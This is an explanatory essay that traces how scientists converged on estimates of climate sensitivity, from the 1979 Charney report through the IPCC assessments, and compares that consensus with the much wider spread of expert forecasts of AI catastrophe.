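# How agreement on climate sensitivity formed, and what AI risk lacks by comparison

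## What is climate sensitivity, and why compare it with AI risk?

Climate sensitivity is how much Earth's surface eventually warms when the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. The air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, so a doubling means about 560. *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes* (Knutti and Hegerl, 2008) traces the estimates back to Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish scientist who estimated 5.5°C in 1896, and Guy Callendar, who estimated 2°C in 1938. Most people now cite the estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment report, gives a best estimate of 3°C and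 a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have no such figure. Some of them think AI may cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human life or control. Expert estimates of the probability range from well under 1% to above 90%. These estimates differ by orders of magnitude, while mainstream estimates of climate sensitivity differ by a factor of about two, even though both groups are reasoning about something nobody has seen happen. The explanation for climate scientists' closer agreement starts with some physics, which needs only a little arithmetic.

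### Forcing, feedback and the warming equation

Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. Forster and colleagues estimate that it reflects about 100 of those watts and sends about 239 back to space as heat. The remainder, about 0.7 watts, is Earth's energy imbalance, and it warms the planet. In a steady climate, the imbalance would average zero.

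Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the heat leaving the Earth. If its concentration doubled overnight, less energy would leave than arrived. Radiative forcing is the size of that imbalance, in watts per square metre, before the surface temperature has responded. Forster and colleagues estimate the forcing from a doubling at 3.93, plus or minus 0.47. Their figure includes quick adjustments in the air and clouds that don't depend on surface warming. This forcing has been fairly well understood for a long time. In 1979, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated it in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* at about 4 watts per square metre, within 25%, and noted that researchers had tested the methods of calculation directly against laboratory measurements.

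Scientists quote the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide because each doubling adds roughly the same forcing. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million adds about as much as going from 560 to 1,120. A smaller rise adds a fraction of that forcing, calculated with a logarithm. In 2018, when the concentration was 408 parts per million, the forcing from carbon dioxide was already about 54% of a doubling's. If a full doubling brings 3°C of warming, that concentration alone would eventually bring about 1.6°C.

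Now the planet warms, and a warmer planet radiates more heat. The feedback parameter, written λ (lambda), is the extra energy that Earth sheds to space for each degree of warming. The energy balance is then:

imbalance = forcing − λ × warming

Warming stops when the imbalance reaches zero, which gives the first form of the warming equation:

warming = forcing / λ

Suppose λ is 1.31 watts per square metre per degree. Just after the doubling the imbalance is 3.93 watts. One degree of warming sheds 1.31 of them and leaves 2.62. A second degree leaves 1.31, a third leaves nothing, and the planet settles 3°C warmer than it began. A smaller λ means that each degree sheds less, so the planet has to warm further before the books balance. (Conventions differ here. Knutti and Hegerl write λ as a positive number, and Forster and colleagues give the same quantity a minus sign.)

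The relation has a second form, which separates the easy part of the problem from the difficult part:

warming = T₀ / (1 − f)

T₀ is the warming that a doubling would cause if nothing on Earth changed except its temperature, which Knutti and Hegerl put at 1.2°C. The feedback fraction, f, measures how much the planet's own reactions add. The two forms agree. Dividing 3.93 watts by 1.2°C shows that an Earth without feedbacks would shed about 3.3 watts for each degree. Feedbacks cancel a fraction f of that loss, so λ equals 3.3 × (1 − f), and substituting this into the first equation gives the second.

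If f is 0.6, the initial 1.2°C of warming sets off changes that add another 0.72°C. That warming adds a further 0.43°C in the same way, and so on in shrinking steps, for a total of 3°C.

In the second form, a symmetric uncertainty about feedbacks becomes a lopsided uncertainty about warming, with a long tail toward higher temperatures. Knutti and Hegerl take 0.65 as a typical value of f for the climate models of their day, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The central value gives 3.4°C of warming, while values one standard deviation below and above it give 2.5°C and 5.5°C. At f = 1 the formula has no finite answer, although Knutti and Hegerl point out that its simple assumptions fail before that point.

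### The feedbacks, and the trouble with clouds

Four feedbacks do most of the work.

- **Water vapour:** warmer air holds more of it, and since water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas, this amplifies the warming.
- **Lapse rate:** this is the rate at which air cools with height, and because the air high above the tropics warms faster than the surface, it radiates more heat to space and offsets part of the water vapour effect.
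- **Snow and ice:** as they melt they expose darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight.
- **Clouds:** they change in amount, height and composition, and each change alters how much sunlight they reflect or how much heat they trap.

Water vapour is the largest of these feedbacks and among the best understood. Hausfather (2018) notes in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* that satellites have recorded water vapour rising in step with air temperature over recent decades. Researchers usually combine it with the lapse rate feedback, and the pair contributes more to warming than any other feedback, while clouds contribute the most uncertainty.

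Clouds are difficult partly because they have two large and opposite effects. Low clouds mostly reflect sunlight, which cools the surface, and high clouds mostly trap outgoing heat, which warms it. Forster and colleagues compare today's energy budget with that of the same atmosphere without clouds. The cloudless Earth reflects 47 watts per square metre less sunlight and emits 28 watts more heat. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre, so if the resulting warming reduced the clouds' reflection by a tenth, that alone would outweigh the original forcing.

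Several cloud changes also happen together. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a plain-language companion to the 2021 IPCC report by Allan, Arias and colleagues, lists the main ones. Low clouds thin out over the subtropical oceans and high clouds rise, and both changes add warming. Towards the poles, clouds come to hold more water droplets and fewer ice crystals, so they reflect more sunlight and offset some of the warming. These changes depend on processes far too small to represent in a general circulation model, a three-dimensional computer simulation of the atmosphere and, in later versions, the ocean. Its builders have to approximate whatever falls between its grid points. Different approximations produced different clouds, and for years model results differed on whether clouds over the subtropical ocean would amplify or restrain warming.

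### Three ways to measure sensitivity

"Climate sensitivity" is a family name, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing up its members.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles. By convention it leaves out the slow response of the ice sheets, which may take millennia. It also takes the doubled concentration as given, so it excludes any extra carbon dioxide that warming releases from soils or oceans.

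Scientists can't double the Earth's carbon dioxide as an experiment, and a full climate model needs more than a thousand simulated years to settle. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, a large 2020 review by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, therefore uses effective climate sensitivity (S) as a substitute for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS). To calculate S, modellers quadruple the carbon dioxide all at once and run the simulation for 150 years. They plot the energy imbalance against the warming, fit a straight line and extend it to the point where the imbalance would be zero. S is half the warming at that point, because quadrupling is two doublings. In the long simulations that Sherwood and colleagues examined, ECS was on average 6% higher than S, and they attach an uncertainty of 20% either way to the difference. S is also useful because it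 tracks how much a model warms over the 21st century under high emissions.

Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1% a year for about 70 years. It is lower than ECS because the ocean is still taking up heat. Forster and colleagues give a best estimate of 1.8°C. At that warming, with λ at 1.31, the planet sheds about 2.4 of the 3.93 watts per square metre added by the doubling, and most of the other 1.6 or so goes into the sea. Recent temperatures constrain TCR better than ECS because TCR is closer to the warming already recorded. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) combined observations through 2024 with 31 climate models and estimated TCR at 1.81°C. The record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised their estimate only slightly.

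### The headline ranges

In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. A likely range therefore leaves up to one chance in three that the true value lies outside it, which is more than everyday usage suggests. As far as anyone can tell, ECS has a single value or something close to it, and the range reflects scientists' uncertainty about that value.

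The IPCC charts its own assessments of ECS in one sequence with the 1979 report. The headline ranges are these:

| Year | Assessment | Range for ECS | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney and colleagues | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0 |
| 1990 | IPCC, first assessment | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0 |
| 2001 | IPCC, third assessment | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0 |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth assessment | 2–4.5°C | 2.3 |
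| 2013 | IPCC, fifth assessment | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0 |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth assessment | 2.5–4°C | 1.6 |

The rows are slightly less comparable than they look. Charney and colleagues gave a central value near 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C but, as Sherwood and colleagues observe, did not try to estimate the probability that the true value lay within that range. The ranges for 2007, 2013 and 2021 are likely ranges in the IPCC's sense. In 2021 the IPCC also gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, whose upper end is 2.5 times its lower end.

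### What the comparison with AI asks

ECS estimates span a factor of two and AI risk forecasts span orders of magnitude, but ECS is a quantity in degrees, while an AI forecast is the probability that an event will happen. The closer climate equivalent would be the probability that ECS exceeds some dangerous value, which scientists are less sure about. The upper end of the very likely range implies about a 5% chance that ECS is above 5°C. Forster and colleagues have only medium confidence in that upper end, and say that current evidence cannot rule out higher values. Comparing the two spreads directly therefore probably somewhat overstates how much more climate scientists agree. There is still a large difference, because AI experts disagree about whether the event they are forecasting is a remote possibility or a near certainty, and no IPCC assessment leaves that open for an ECS above 5°C.

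Three ingredients could account for the difference.

Estimates of climate sensitivity rest partly on physical law. Energy is conserved whether the atmosphere contains 280 or 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so the warming equation can be applied to conditions nobody has observed. A counterpart for AI would be a reliable relation between something engineers can measure in a system today and the harm a more capable system would do.

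Climate scientists also have an observational record. Earth has warmed by about 1.1°C since 1850 as greenhouse gases rose, instruments have measured the heat entering the ocean, and ice ages and ancient warm periods show how the planet settled under other conditions. None of these is the doubling of carbon dioxide used to define climate sensitivity, but each is a case of the same planet responding to a change in its energy budget. The corresponding record for AI would consist of failures and near misses similar enough to the feared catastrophe to be informative about it.

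The last is a set of independent constraints, meaning separate lines of evidence about the same number that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Sherwood and colleagues give a made-up example in which one line of evidence shows that sensitivity is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4°C. Each leaves a wide range open, and the two might even appear to conflict, but together they confine the answer to between 3 and 4°C. This narrowing depends on the errors being separate. Ten AI forecasters who have all read the same arguments may therefore provide little more than one line of evidence.

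## How did the 1979 report arrive at 1.5–4.5°C?

Nine scientists produced the range of 1.5–4.5°C after a five-day meeting in July 1979, but people had been attempting the same calculation for more than 80 years. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming for each season and each ten degrees of latitude. He found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 5°C of warming near the equator and 6°C in the far north, assuming no change in cloud cover or in the heat carried by winds and ocean currents. He was mainly interested in the ice ages. Nobody knew how much carbon dioxide the air had held during one, so he ran the calculation backwards and inferred that the gas would have to fall to 55–62% of its level in his own day to cool the middle latitudes by 4–5°C.

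Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald's *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967) gave the first version that specialists found plausible, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) online history of climate models. Manabe and Wetherald reduced the atmosphere to a single column of air representing the global average. They let the column's water vapour increase as it warmed, so that its relative humidity (the vapour in the air as a share of the most it could hold) stayed constant. This made the surface almost twice as sensitive as it would be with a fixed amount of vapour. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021) gives the results as 2.36°C of warming when carbon dioxide doubles from 300 to 600 parts per million and 2.28°C of cooling when it halves.

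### Five days and a smaller question

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could rely on studies that forecast warming from carbon dioxide. The Academy chose reviewers from outside its own Climate Research Board, hoping they would be unbiased, and appointed Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as chair. The group met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July, and some members kept consulting one another over the following weeks.

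A full answer would have needed forecasts of how much fuel people would burn, how many trees they would cut down, how much of the carbon would stay in the air and how societies would cope. Charney and colleagues did not consider themselves competent to predict human society. They summarised other people's work on where the carbon goes and concentrated on the smaller question of how the climate would respond to a known rise in carbon dioxide.

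They also simplified that question. James Hansen ran one of the two climate models the group relied on, and he joined the meeting by speakerphone. In *Charney's Puzzle* (Hansen, 2024), he credits Charney with two choices that kept the result useful. Charney asked for the eventual warming, whatever the date, and he held the ice sheets fixed. The science of 1979 could not handle the pace of ocean warming or the melting of ice sheets, and Hansen thinks a forecast for particular decades would soon have gone wrong. The estimate has therefore lasted partly because the group left out the timing of the warming and changes in the ice sheets.

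### The calculation on paper

The group's simpler estimate starts from the equation warming = forcing / λ. The group took the forcing to be 4 watts per square metre, give or take 25%, and rejected a recent estimate of 6 to 8 watts as the product of a crude calculation.

The group next needed λ, the extra heat that Earth sheds for each degree of warming. An ideal radiator at Earth's temperature sheds about 4 watts more per degree, so without feedbacks doubling CO2 brings 1°C of warming (the later figure is 1.2°C). The group then assumed, as Manabe and Wetherald had, that relative humidity stays constant. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which cuts λ to 2 and raises the warming to 2°C. The group allowed an error of 0.5 either way in λ for possible changes in humidity, clouds and the rate at which air cools with height.

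Melting snow and ice lower λ further. Estimates of the reduction ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and the group took 0.3 as a likely value. It settled on a λ of 1.7, give or take 0.8, and the division gives:

4 / 2.5 = 1.6°C

4 / 1.7 = 2.4°C

4 / 0.9 = 4.4°C

The group reported a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C, with 2.4°C as a likely value. An error of 0.8 in λ lowers the central estimate by 0.8°C in one direction and raises it by about 2°C in the other, so the 1979 range already had a long upper tail.

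This range is narrower than the group's own inputs justify, because it holds the forcing at exactly 4 watts. Letting the forcing vary between 3 and 5 watts widens the range to 1.2–5.6°C, although both errors would have to reach their limits together to produce those extremes. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, Bony, Stevens and colleagues (2011) could not tell how the group had arrived at its allowance of 0.5 for humidity, clouds and cooling with height, and suggested that the group may have chosen it partly to stay consistent with the general circulation models.

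Clouds ended up in that allowance because nobody could calculate how they would change as the world warmed. The group estimated that 1% more cloud at every level would reduce the sunlight Earth absorbs by 0.9 watts per square metre and the heat it loses by 0.5 watts. The net cooling of 0.4 watts would cancel a tenth of the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. Only a general circulation model could address whether a warmer world would have more or less cloud, and at what height, but the group described clouds as one of the weakest links in such models. A modeller could adjust the clouds to match observations without knowing whether they would respond correctly to more carbon dioxide.

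### Five runs of two models

The headline estimate rests mainly on general circulation models. The group had five model runs, three from Manabe's team at Princeton and two from Hansen's at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. The teams had built their models independently. Only one of the five results had been published.

| Run | Model Earth | Seasons | Clouds can change | Warming per doubling | How the group knew of it |
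|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, first | Simplified sector | No | No | about 3°C | Published paper |
| Manabe, second | Simplified sector | No | Yes | about 3°C | Unpublished manuscript |
| Manabe, third | Realistic globe | Yes | No | about 2°C | Personal communication |
| Hansen, first | Realistic globe | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| Hansen, second | Realistic globe | No | Yes | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

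None of these runs let ocean currents carry heat. Hansen's model divided the world into cells of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, which the group thought was perhaps only marginally good enough for climate prediction. The group got Manabe's 2°C by halving the warming from a run with quadrupled carbon dioxide. In a footnote, it warned that the effect of snow and ice might not scale proportionally, because all of the Arctic's summer ice had melted in that run.

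The group could have averaged the five numbers. Instead it tried to work out in which direction each model was wrong.

Much of the report's argument concerned rising moist air. Hansen's model let columns of moist air climb through dry and stable layers without mixing with the air around them. The columns rose too high, and the group thought the extra vapour and cloud at those heights exaggerated the warming. Manabe's model lifted moist air only where a layer was both saturated and unstable, which probably carried too little of it upwards. Modellers partly tested this explanation by putting a scheme like Manabe's into a version of Hansen's model, with sea temperatures held fixed, and found that vapour and cloud climbed much less.

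The models' snow and ice also suggested that Hansen's results were too high and Manabe's too low. The edge of the snow and ice was too close to the equator in Hansen's first run, which left too much bright, sunlit surface to melt, and too close to the pole in Manabe's first two. The group therefore treated Manabe's results as a lower bound and Hansen's as an upper bound. It used 2°C for the lower bound. For the upper bound, it used 3.5°C from the Hansen run it considered more realistic, rather than 3.9°C from the other.

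Charney and colleagues called these bounds "at best informed guesses", which seems fair. The 2°C came from Manabe's third run, but their complaint about snow and ice concerned his first and second runs, which had given 3°C. In an appendix, they say they inferred the misplaced snow edges from changes in how much sunlight the surface reflected, and could not explain why the models differed.

They then lowered the bottom of the range by only 0.5°C, because they had found no evidence that low or middle clouds would do much to restrain the warming, and raised the top by 1°C, because they were less sure about high clouds.

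2 − 0.5 = 1.5°C

3.5 + 1 = 4.5°C

The report put the most probable value near 3°C without explaining why. That value is the midpoint of the range, close to the average of the five runs (3.1°C), and 0.6°C higher than the likely value from the calculation on paper.

The two routes produced nearly the same range, 1.6–4.5°C from the calculation on paper and 1.5–4.5°C from the models. This agreement is less impressive if the group chose its allowance for clouds with the models' results in mind, as Bony and colleagues suspect. But the paper calculation also let the group explain in ordinary physical terms why the models showed warming, so it did not have to take a complicated computer program on trust. Bony and colleagues think this is why the report has held up so well.

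### Half a degree on each side?

Climate scientists often tell a shorter story. Gavin Schmidt's *Climate sensitivity* (2006) says that Charney averaged Manabe's 2°C and Hansen's 4°C to get 3°C, then added half a degree at each end for error. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, gave the same account in 2005 and commented that the range stood on "rather shaky grounds". The journalist Richard Kerr, in *Science* (2004), traced the story to Manabe. In that version, Manabe reported 2°C on the first day of the meeting, Hansen reported 4°C on the next, and Charney picked half a degree as a reasonable margin.

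The published derivation instead starts with an upper bound of 3.5°C and uses unequal margins, with a reason given for each. The two accounts reach the same range only because adding 1°C to 3.5°C and adding 0.5°C to 4°C both give 4.5°C.

Both accounts could be true, because Charney may have proposed the range at the meeting and the group may have worked out its reasons in the weeks of consultation that followed. The order is hard to establish because Manabe supplied results but was not one of the group's nine members, and Kerr's article appeared 25 years later. Hansen recalls that his model gave about 4°C, which fits the 3.9°C run. On either account, the range came from a judgement about two models rather than a statistical derivation.

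The group gave a "probable error" of 1.5°C without stating a probability, which leaves the term somewhat ambiguous. In older statistical usage, a probable error defines an interval with an even chance of containing the true value. Hansen writes that Charney later explained the range similarly, as having at least a 50% chance of being right.

An even chance is considerably weaker than the IPCC's "likely", so later assessors made a stronger claim when they kept the same numbers and called them likely. If the errors follow a bell curve and the 1979 range had exactly a 50% chance of being right, a range with a 66% chance would run from about 0.9 to 5.1°C. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Hausfather that the 1979 estimate of uncertainty was much too small, given how much the group did not know.

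### The evidence the group did without

The 1979 report used neither measured warming nor evidence from ancient climates to estimate climate sensitivity, which may surprise readers who assume the case for it began with thermometer records.

Temperature records were of little use at the time. Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, points out that the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century. The group's own figures show why carbon dioxide's effect would have been hard to detect. The group put the concentration at about 290 parts per million in the mid-nineteenth century and 334 in 1979, a rise that produces about a fifth of the forcing from a doubling. At 3°C per doubling, this would eventually cause 0.6°C of warming, and the ocean was still delaying some of that.

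The ice ages didn't help the group work out climate sensitivity either. Geologists knew the world had been colder, but ice-core records of carbon dioxide only began to appear shortly after the report, so the group was not much better able than Arrhenius to estimate how much cooling went with a given drop in carbon dioxide. Bony and colleagues also note that the group said little about other natural experiments, such as the cooling after a large volcanic eruption.

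Observations tested parts of the calculation, but none tested how far the whole planet warms when its energy budget changes. Laboratory tests and satellite measurements had supported the methods for calculating how the air absorbs and emits heat. Instruments had recorded the rise in carbon dioxide since 1958. Radioactive traces from nuclear weapons tests helped to show how quickly surface water sinks into the layers below. The general circulation models reproduced the climate of the time reasonably well when averaged over the globe or over bands of latitude. They did badly on particular regions, and the group did not trust their regional results.

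The most influential estimate of climate sensitivity began with plenty of physical theory, few independent constraints, and no observational record of the planet's response. Manabe's and Hansen's teams had worked separately, but both had to approximate clouds, which nobody understood. Although physical theory alone is not enough to settle such a number, the group had good reason to expect substantial warming and had a rough idea of its size.

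Later warming has been broadly consistent with the report's estimate. Nicholls calculates that carbon dioxide rose by about 21% in the 40 years after the meeting and the surface warmed by about 0.66°C, roughly what a sensitivity of 2.5°C per doubling would produce. He considers this a stringent test, because someone in 1979 who knew nothing of the theory might as easily have expected no change or a slight cooling. It is a good test of whether the group had the direction and approximate size of the warming right, but a weaker test of the 3°C estimate, because other gases and air pollution also affected the temperature and the ocean had not yet fully warmed in response.

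### Looking for something that would cancel the warming

The group had no record to check its answer against, so it looked for ways the answer might be wrong. It considered the known effects that could oppose the warming, such as an increase in low or middle cloud, and concluded that none appeared as strong as the amplifying effect of water vapour. It also looked for effects that other scientists had overlooked or underestimated, and found none that could make the warming negligible or reverse it.

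By a rough calculation, to stop the warming at half a degree, Earth would have to shed an extra 8 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, twice as much as the group thought it would shed with no feedbacks. If clouds did this by thickening at every level, the group's figures imply that half a degree of warming would have to produce about 8% more cloud.

Charney and colleagues acknowledged that their search could have missed something, and that they could never be sure a badly estimated or wholly overlooked effect would not overturn their conclusions. In their summary, they mention only effects that would reduce the warming. They do not report a comparable search for effects that might push it above 4.5°C.

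The group did find that the ocean could delay the warming by decades. Modellers had usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so of the ocean mattered at first, and that this layer would come close to its final temperature in about a decade. The group pointed out that winds push surface water down into the layers beneath across more than half of the ocean's area. Over several decades, those layers make the ocean's capacity to absorb heat nearly ten times larger. Bony and colleagues regard the ocean as the weakest part of the report, and Hansen writes that the delay turned out to last centuries and to depend on climate sensitivity itself. Both criticisms concern how the ocean slows the warming, and neither gives a reason to expect the ocean to prevent it.

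The delay could also explain why no warming was visible in 1979. If the ocean was absorbing the heat, temperatures might change little while carbon dioxide kept accumulating, and by the time the change was clear, much more would be on its way. The group cautioned that the world might get no warning until appreciable climate change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Climate Research Board, was blunter in his foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The group recommended no policy. Looking back, Hansen asks whether the scientists should have given stronger and clearer advice at a time when President Jimmy Carter was urging Americans to shift to coal.

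## Why did the range barely move for four decades?

The 1979 range had critics from the start. That October, the Academy's own Climate Research Board complained of the study's "hurried and irregular procedures" (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010, *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*). Many climate scientists also thought the models too incomplete to trust. One other estimate was available, from JASON, a panel of physicists who mostly advised the US government on defence. Its members had built their own climate model and got 2–3°C, but climate specialists considered the model too simple.

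The Academy revisited the question in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: A Second Assessment* (1982). The panel reviewed research published since 1979, including a few papers that suggested a lower sensitivity, and saw no need to revise the estimate substantially. It still could not tell whether clouds would add to the warming or reduce it. A third Academy report, *Changing Climate* (1983), kept the range of 1.5–4.5°C but judged the lower half more probable, because the world had warmed rather little over the previous century.

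The IPCC adopted the range in its first report, in 1990. The report found no compelling evidence to favor any part of the range, and used 2.5°C as a "best guess" for its projections. The second report, in 1995, repeated the range and the best guess. The third, in 2001, repeated the range, which was still an informal reading of model results and did not correspond to any particular probability.

The IPCC first changed the range in 2007, when it raised the bottom to 2°C. It called 2–4.5°C likely, gave about 3°C as the most likely value, and judged a sensitivity above 1.5°C very likely. In 2013 it lowered the bottom to 1.5°C again and gave no best estimate, explaining in a footnote that the lines of evidence no longer agreed on one. It did say more about the extremes than it had in earlier reports, putting the chance of a value below 1°C at no more than 5% and the chance of one above 6°C at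 no more than 10%.

Dana Nuccitelli, who writes about climate science, commented on *Just one number*, a Making Science Public blog post from the day the IPCC released its 2013 summary. Nuccitelli pointed out that evidence from ancient climates and complex models still supported a range of 2–4.5°C, with 3°C most likely. The lower values came from a few recent studies that combined simpler models with recent temperature and ocean measurements.

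### An anchor for scientists and policymakers

Over those years, the same two numbers were at different times an informed guess by nine people, a summary of model results, and a range with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. *Anchoring devices in science for policy* (1998), by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues, argued that scientists had kept the numbers fixed by letting their meaning change. They called the range an "anchoring device" because modellers, other scientists and policymakers could all rely on it without agreeing on exactly what it meant.

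Lahn's *Boundary Objects* summarises the history behind this argument. Modellers began by doubling carbon dioxide as a standard test for comparing models, so the result described the model. When they later had to explain their findings to governments, the range of results became shorthand for how much the real climate would warm. In 1995 Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC and had been a member of the nine-person 1979 group, presented the range as one of his key messages to the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. Policymakers took the range to describe a measurable property of the climate, and their interest gave scientists a new reason to try to measure it.

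The range also did not change when model results moved outside it. By 1990 general circulation models had produced sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.2°C, yet the IPCC kept the top of its range at 4.5°C. The IPCC had some reason to be cautious, even though this looks like anchoring. A single British model produced both extremes, depending on how its builders represented clouds.

In 2008, Knutti and Hegerl asked whether scientists were "just anchored on a consensus range". They replied that many different lines of evidence now supported the range, including twentieth-century warming, volcanic eruptions, the last ice age and much older climates. Most of the thorough studies found a most likely value between 2 and 3.5°C, and no credible line of evidence supported a very high or very low one. Sensitivity in the newest general circulation models ranged from 2.1 to 4.4°C. Knutti and Hegerl conceded that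 one could read the stable spread as "disturbingly little progress", or as a sign that the results depended little on the details of the models.

This is a good answer to the charge that scientists clung to a number without evidence. It is a weaker answer to van der Sluijs and colleagues, whose account could hold even if the range was right, since a range can be both well supported and convenient. Much of the evidence that Knutti and Hegerl cite also did not exist in 1982 or 1990, when assessors had little to rely on besides models and a short record of modest warming. Anchoring therefore seems a better explanation for the first two decades than for the third.

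Even in the third decade, the models may have agreed partly because their builders knew what to expect. *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity* (Huybers, 2010) examined 12 model runs from the 2007 IPCC report. Models with a strong cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedbacks from water vapour and from snow and ice. The runs implied a 95% interval of 2.1–5.5°C, which widened to 1.9–8.0°C when Huybers removed this offsetting. Real physical links between the feedbacks could produce the pattern, but so could modellers who adjusted their models to fit observations or distrusted results far from the 1979 range. If modellers did that, their results were not a fully independent check on that range.

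The 2013 revision is hard to interpret. Assessors lowered the bottom of the range in response to new evidence, which suggests they weren't ignoring it. But they returned it to exactly the old number and kept the old top as well.

### What experts said when asked separately

A shared range can hide disagreement among the people who accept it. Mike Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-Seeking* describes how some political philosophers think assessments that aim for consensus cover up legitimate dissent. Interviewing scientists one at a time is a fairly direct way to test this for climate sensitivity.

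Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995) and asked each for a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity. Most of the distributions centred between 2 and 4°C and overlapped heavily, but their widths differed a good deal, and several had appreciable probability above 4.5°C. One scientist expected about 0.3°C, far below everyone else, and was sure enough to consider the whole 1.5–4.5°C range practically impossible.

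The range did conceal some disagreement. Fifteen of the experts differed mainly over how uncertain to be, and the sixteenth rejected the consensus outright. The experts were hand-picked, not randomly sampled, so this doesn't show that about 6% of climate scientists held that view. Averaging all 16 answers would have produced a slightly lower estimate than averaging the first fifteen, and would not have shown that one expert disagreed completely.

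Interviews like these have limits as evidence about the climate. Knutti and Hegerl warn that experts tend to be overconfident and often leave their assumptions unclear. Experts already know how much the world has warmed and how cold the last ice age was, so combining their opinions with those same observations risks counting the observations twice.

Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues ran a similar exercise 15 years later, in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories of radiative forcing* (2010). They interviewed 14 leading climate scientists, all of whom named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming. Ten put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, the top of the likely range the IPCC had published three years earlier, at more than 17%. If a likely range leaves 34% of the probability outside it, split equally, each end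 gets 17%. On that reading, most of these experts thought high values were more probable than the IPCC's range implied. In 1995, by contrast, the most striking dissent had been at the low end.

Most of the 14 also expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next 20 years.

### Why the top of the range is hard to lower

There was a mathematical argument for that pessimism. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, started from the second form of the warming equation, in which f is the feedback fraction:

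warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

f = 0.5 gives 2.4°C

f = 0.6 gives 3.0°C

f = 0.7 gives 4.0°C

f = 0.8 gives 6.0°C

Equal steps in f produce warming steps of 0.6, 1 and 2°C, which creates the long upper tail. Clouds make f uncertain, but the same uncertainty from any other source would stretch the upper end in the same way. RealClimate noted at the time that papers from the 1980s had already shown essentially the same result.

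Roe and Baker also made the more provocative claim that learning more about feedbacks would hardly help. They focused on the interval from 4.5 to 8°C, just above the IPCC's range, and found that its probability barely changed as the uncertainty in f shrank. The table shows why, using their formula with an average f of 0.65 and errors that follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of f | Middle 66% of outcomes | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance above 8°C |
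|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2–7.5°C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 2.4–5.8°C | 20% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 2.7–4.7°C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.0–4.0°C | 5% | under 0.1% |

(The last column includes cases where f reaches 1 or more and the formula breaks down.)

Halving the uncertainty about feedbacks, from 0.20 to 0.10, would take a great deal of research, and the chance of 4.5–8°C would still be 18%. Better knowledge would make the most extreme outcomes less likely, but much of that probability would move to the interval just below them. Roe and Baker thought this was a likely reason three decades of work had not narrowed the range, and they did not expect the next IPCC range to differ greatly.

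The main objection is based on the second column, which shows a different pattern. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, pointed out that Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty in two different ways, using the standard deviation for feedbacks and the chance of landing in one fixed interval for warming. That chance is a poor measure of spread because it is close to zero when the distribution is very narrow, rises as the distribution widens, and falls again when it becomes very wide. There is therefore always a middle range of widths where the chance hardly changes. With an ordinary measure of spread, the uncertainty in warming shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in f. In the table, halving the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.10 cuts the width of the middle 66% from 5.3 to 2.0°C.

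Hannart and colleagues were right about this, and their correction means that research on feedbacks was worth doing. They also estimated the standard deviation of f at about 0.09, compared with 0.13 in Roe and Baker's illustration. A value of 0.09 is already near the point where the chance of 4.5–8°C starts to fall steeply. But the lower figure comes from the spread among climate models, which understates the real uncertainty if some of the offsetting that Huybers found is artificial.

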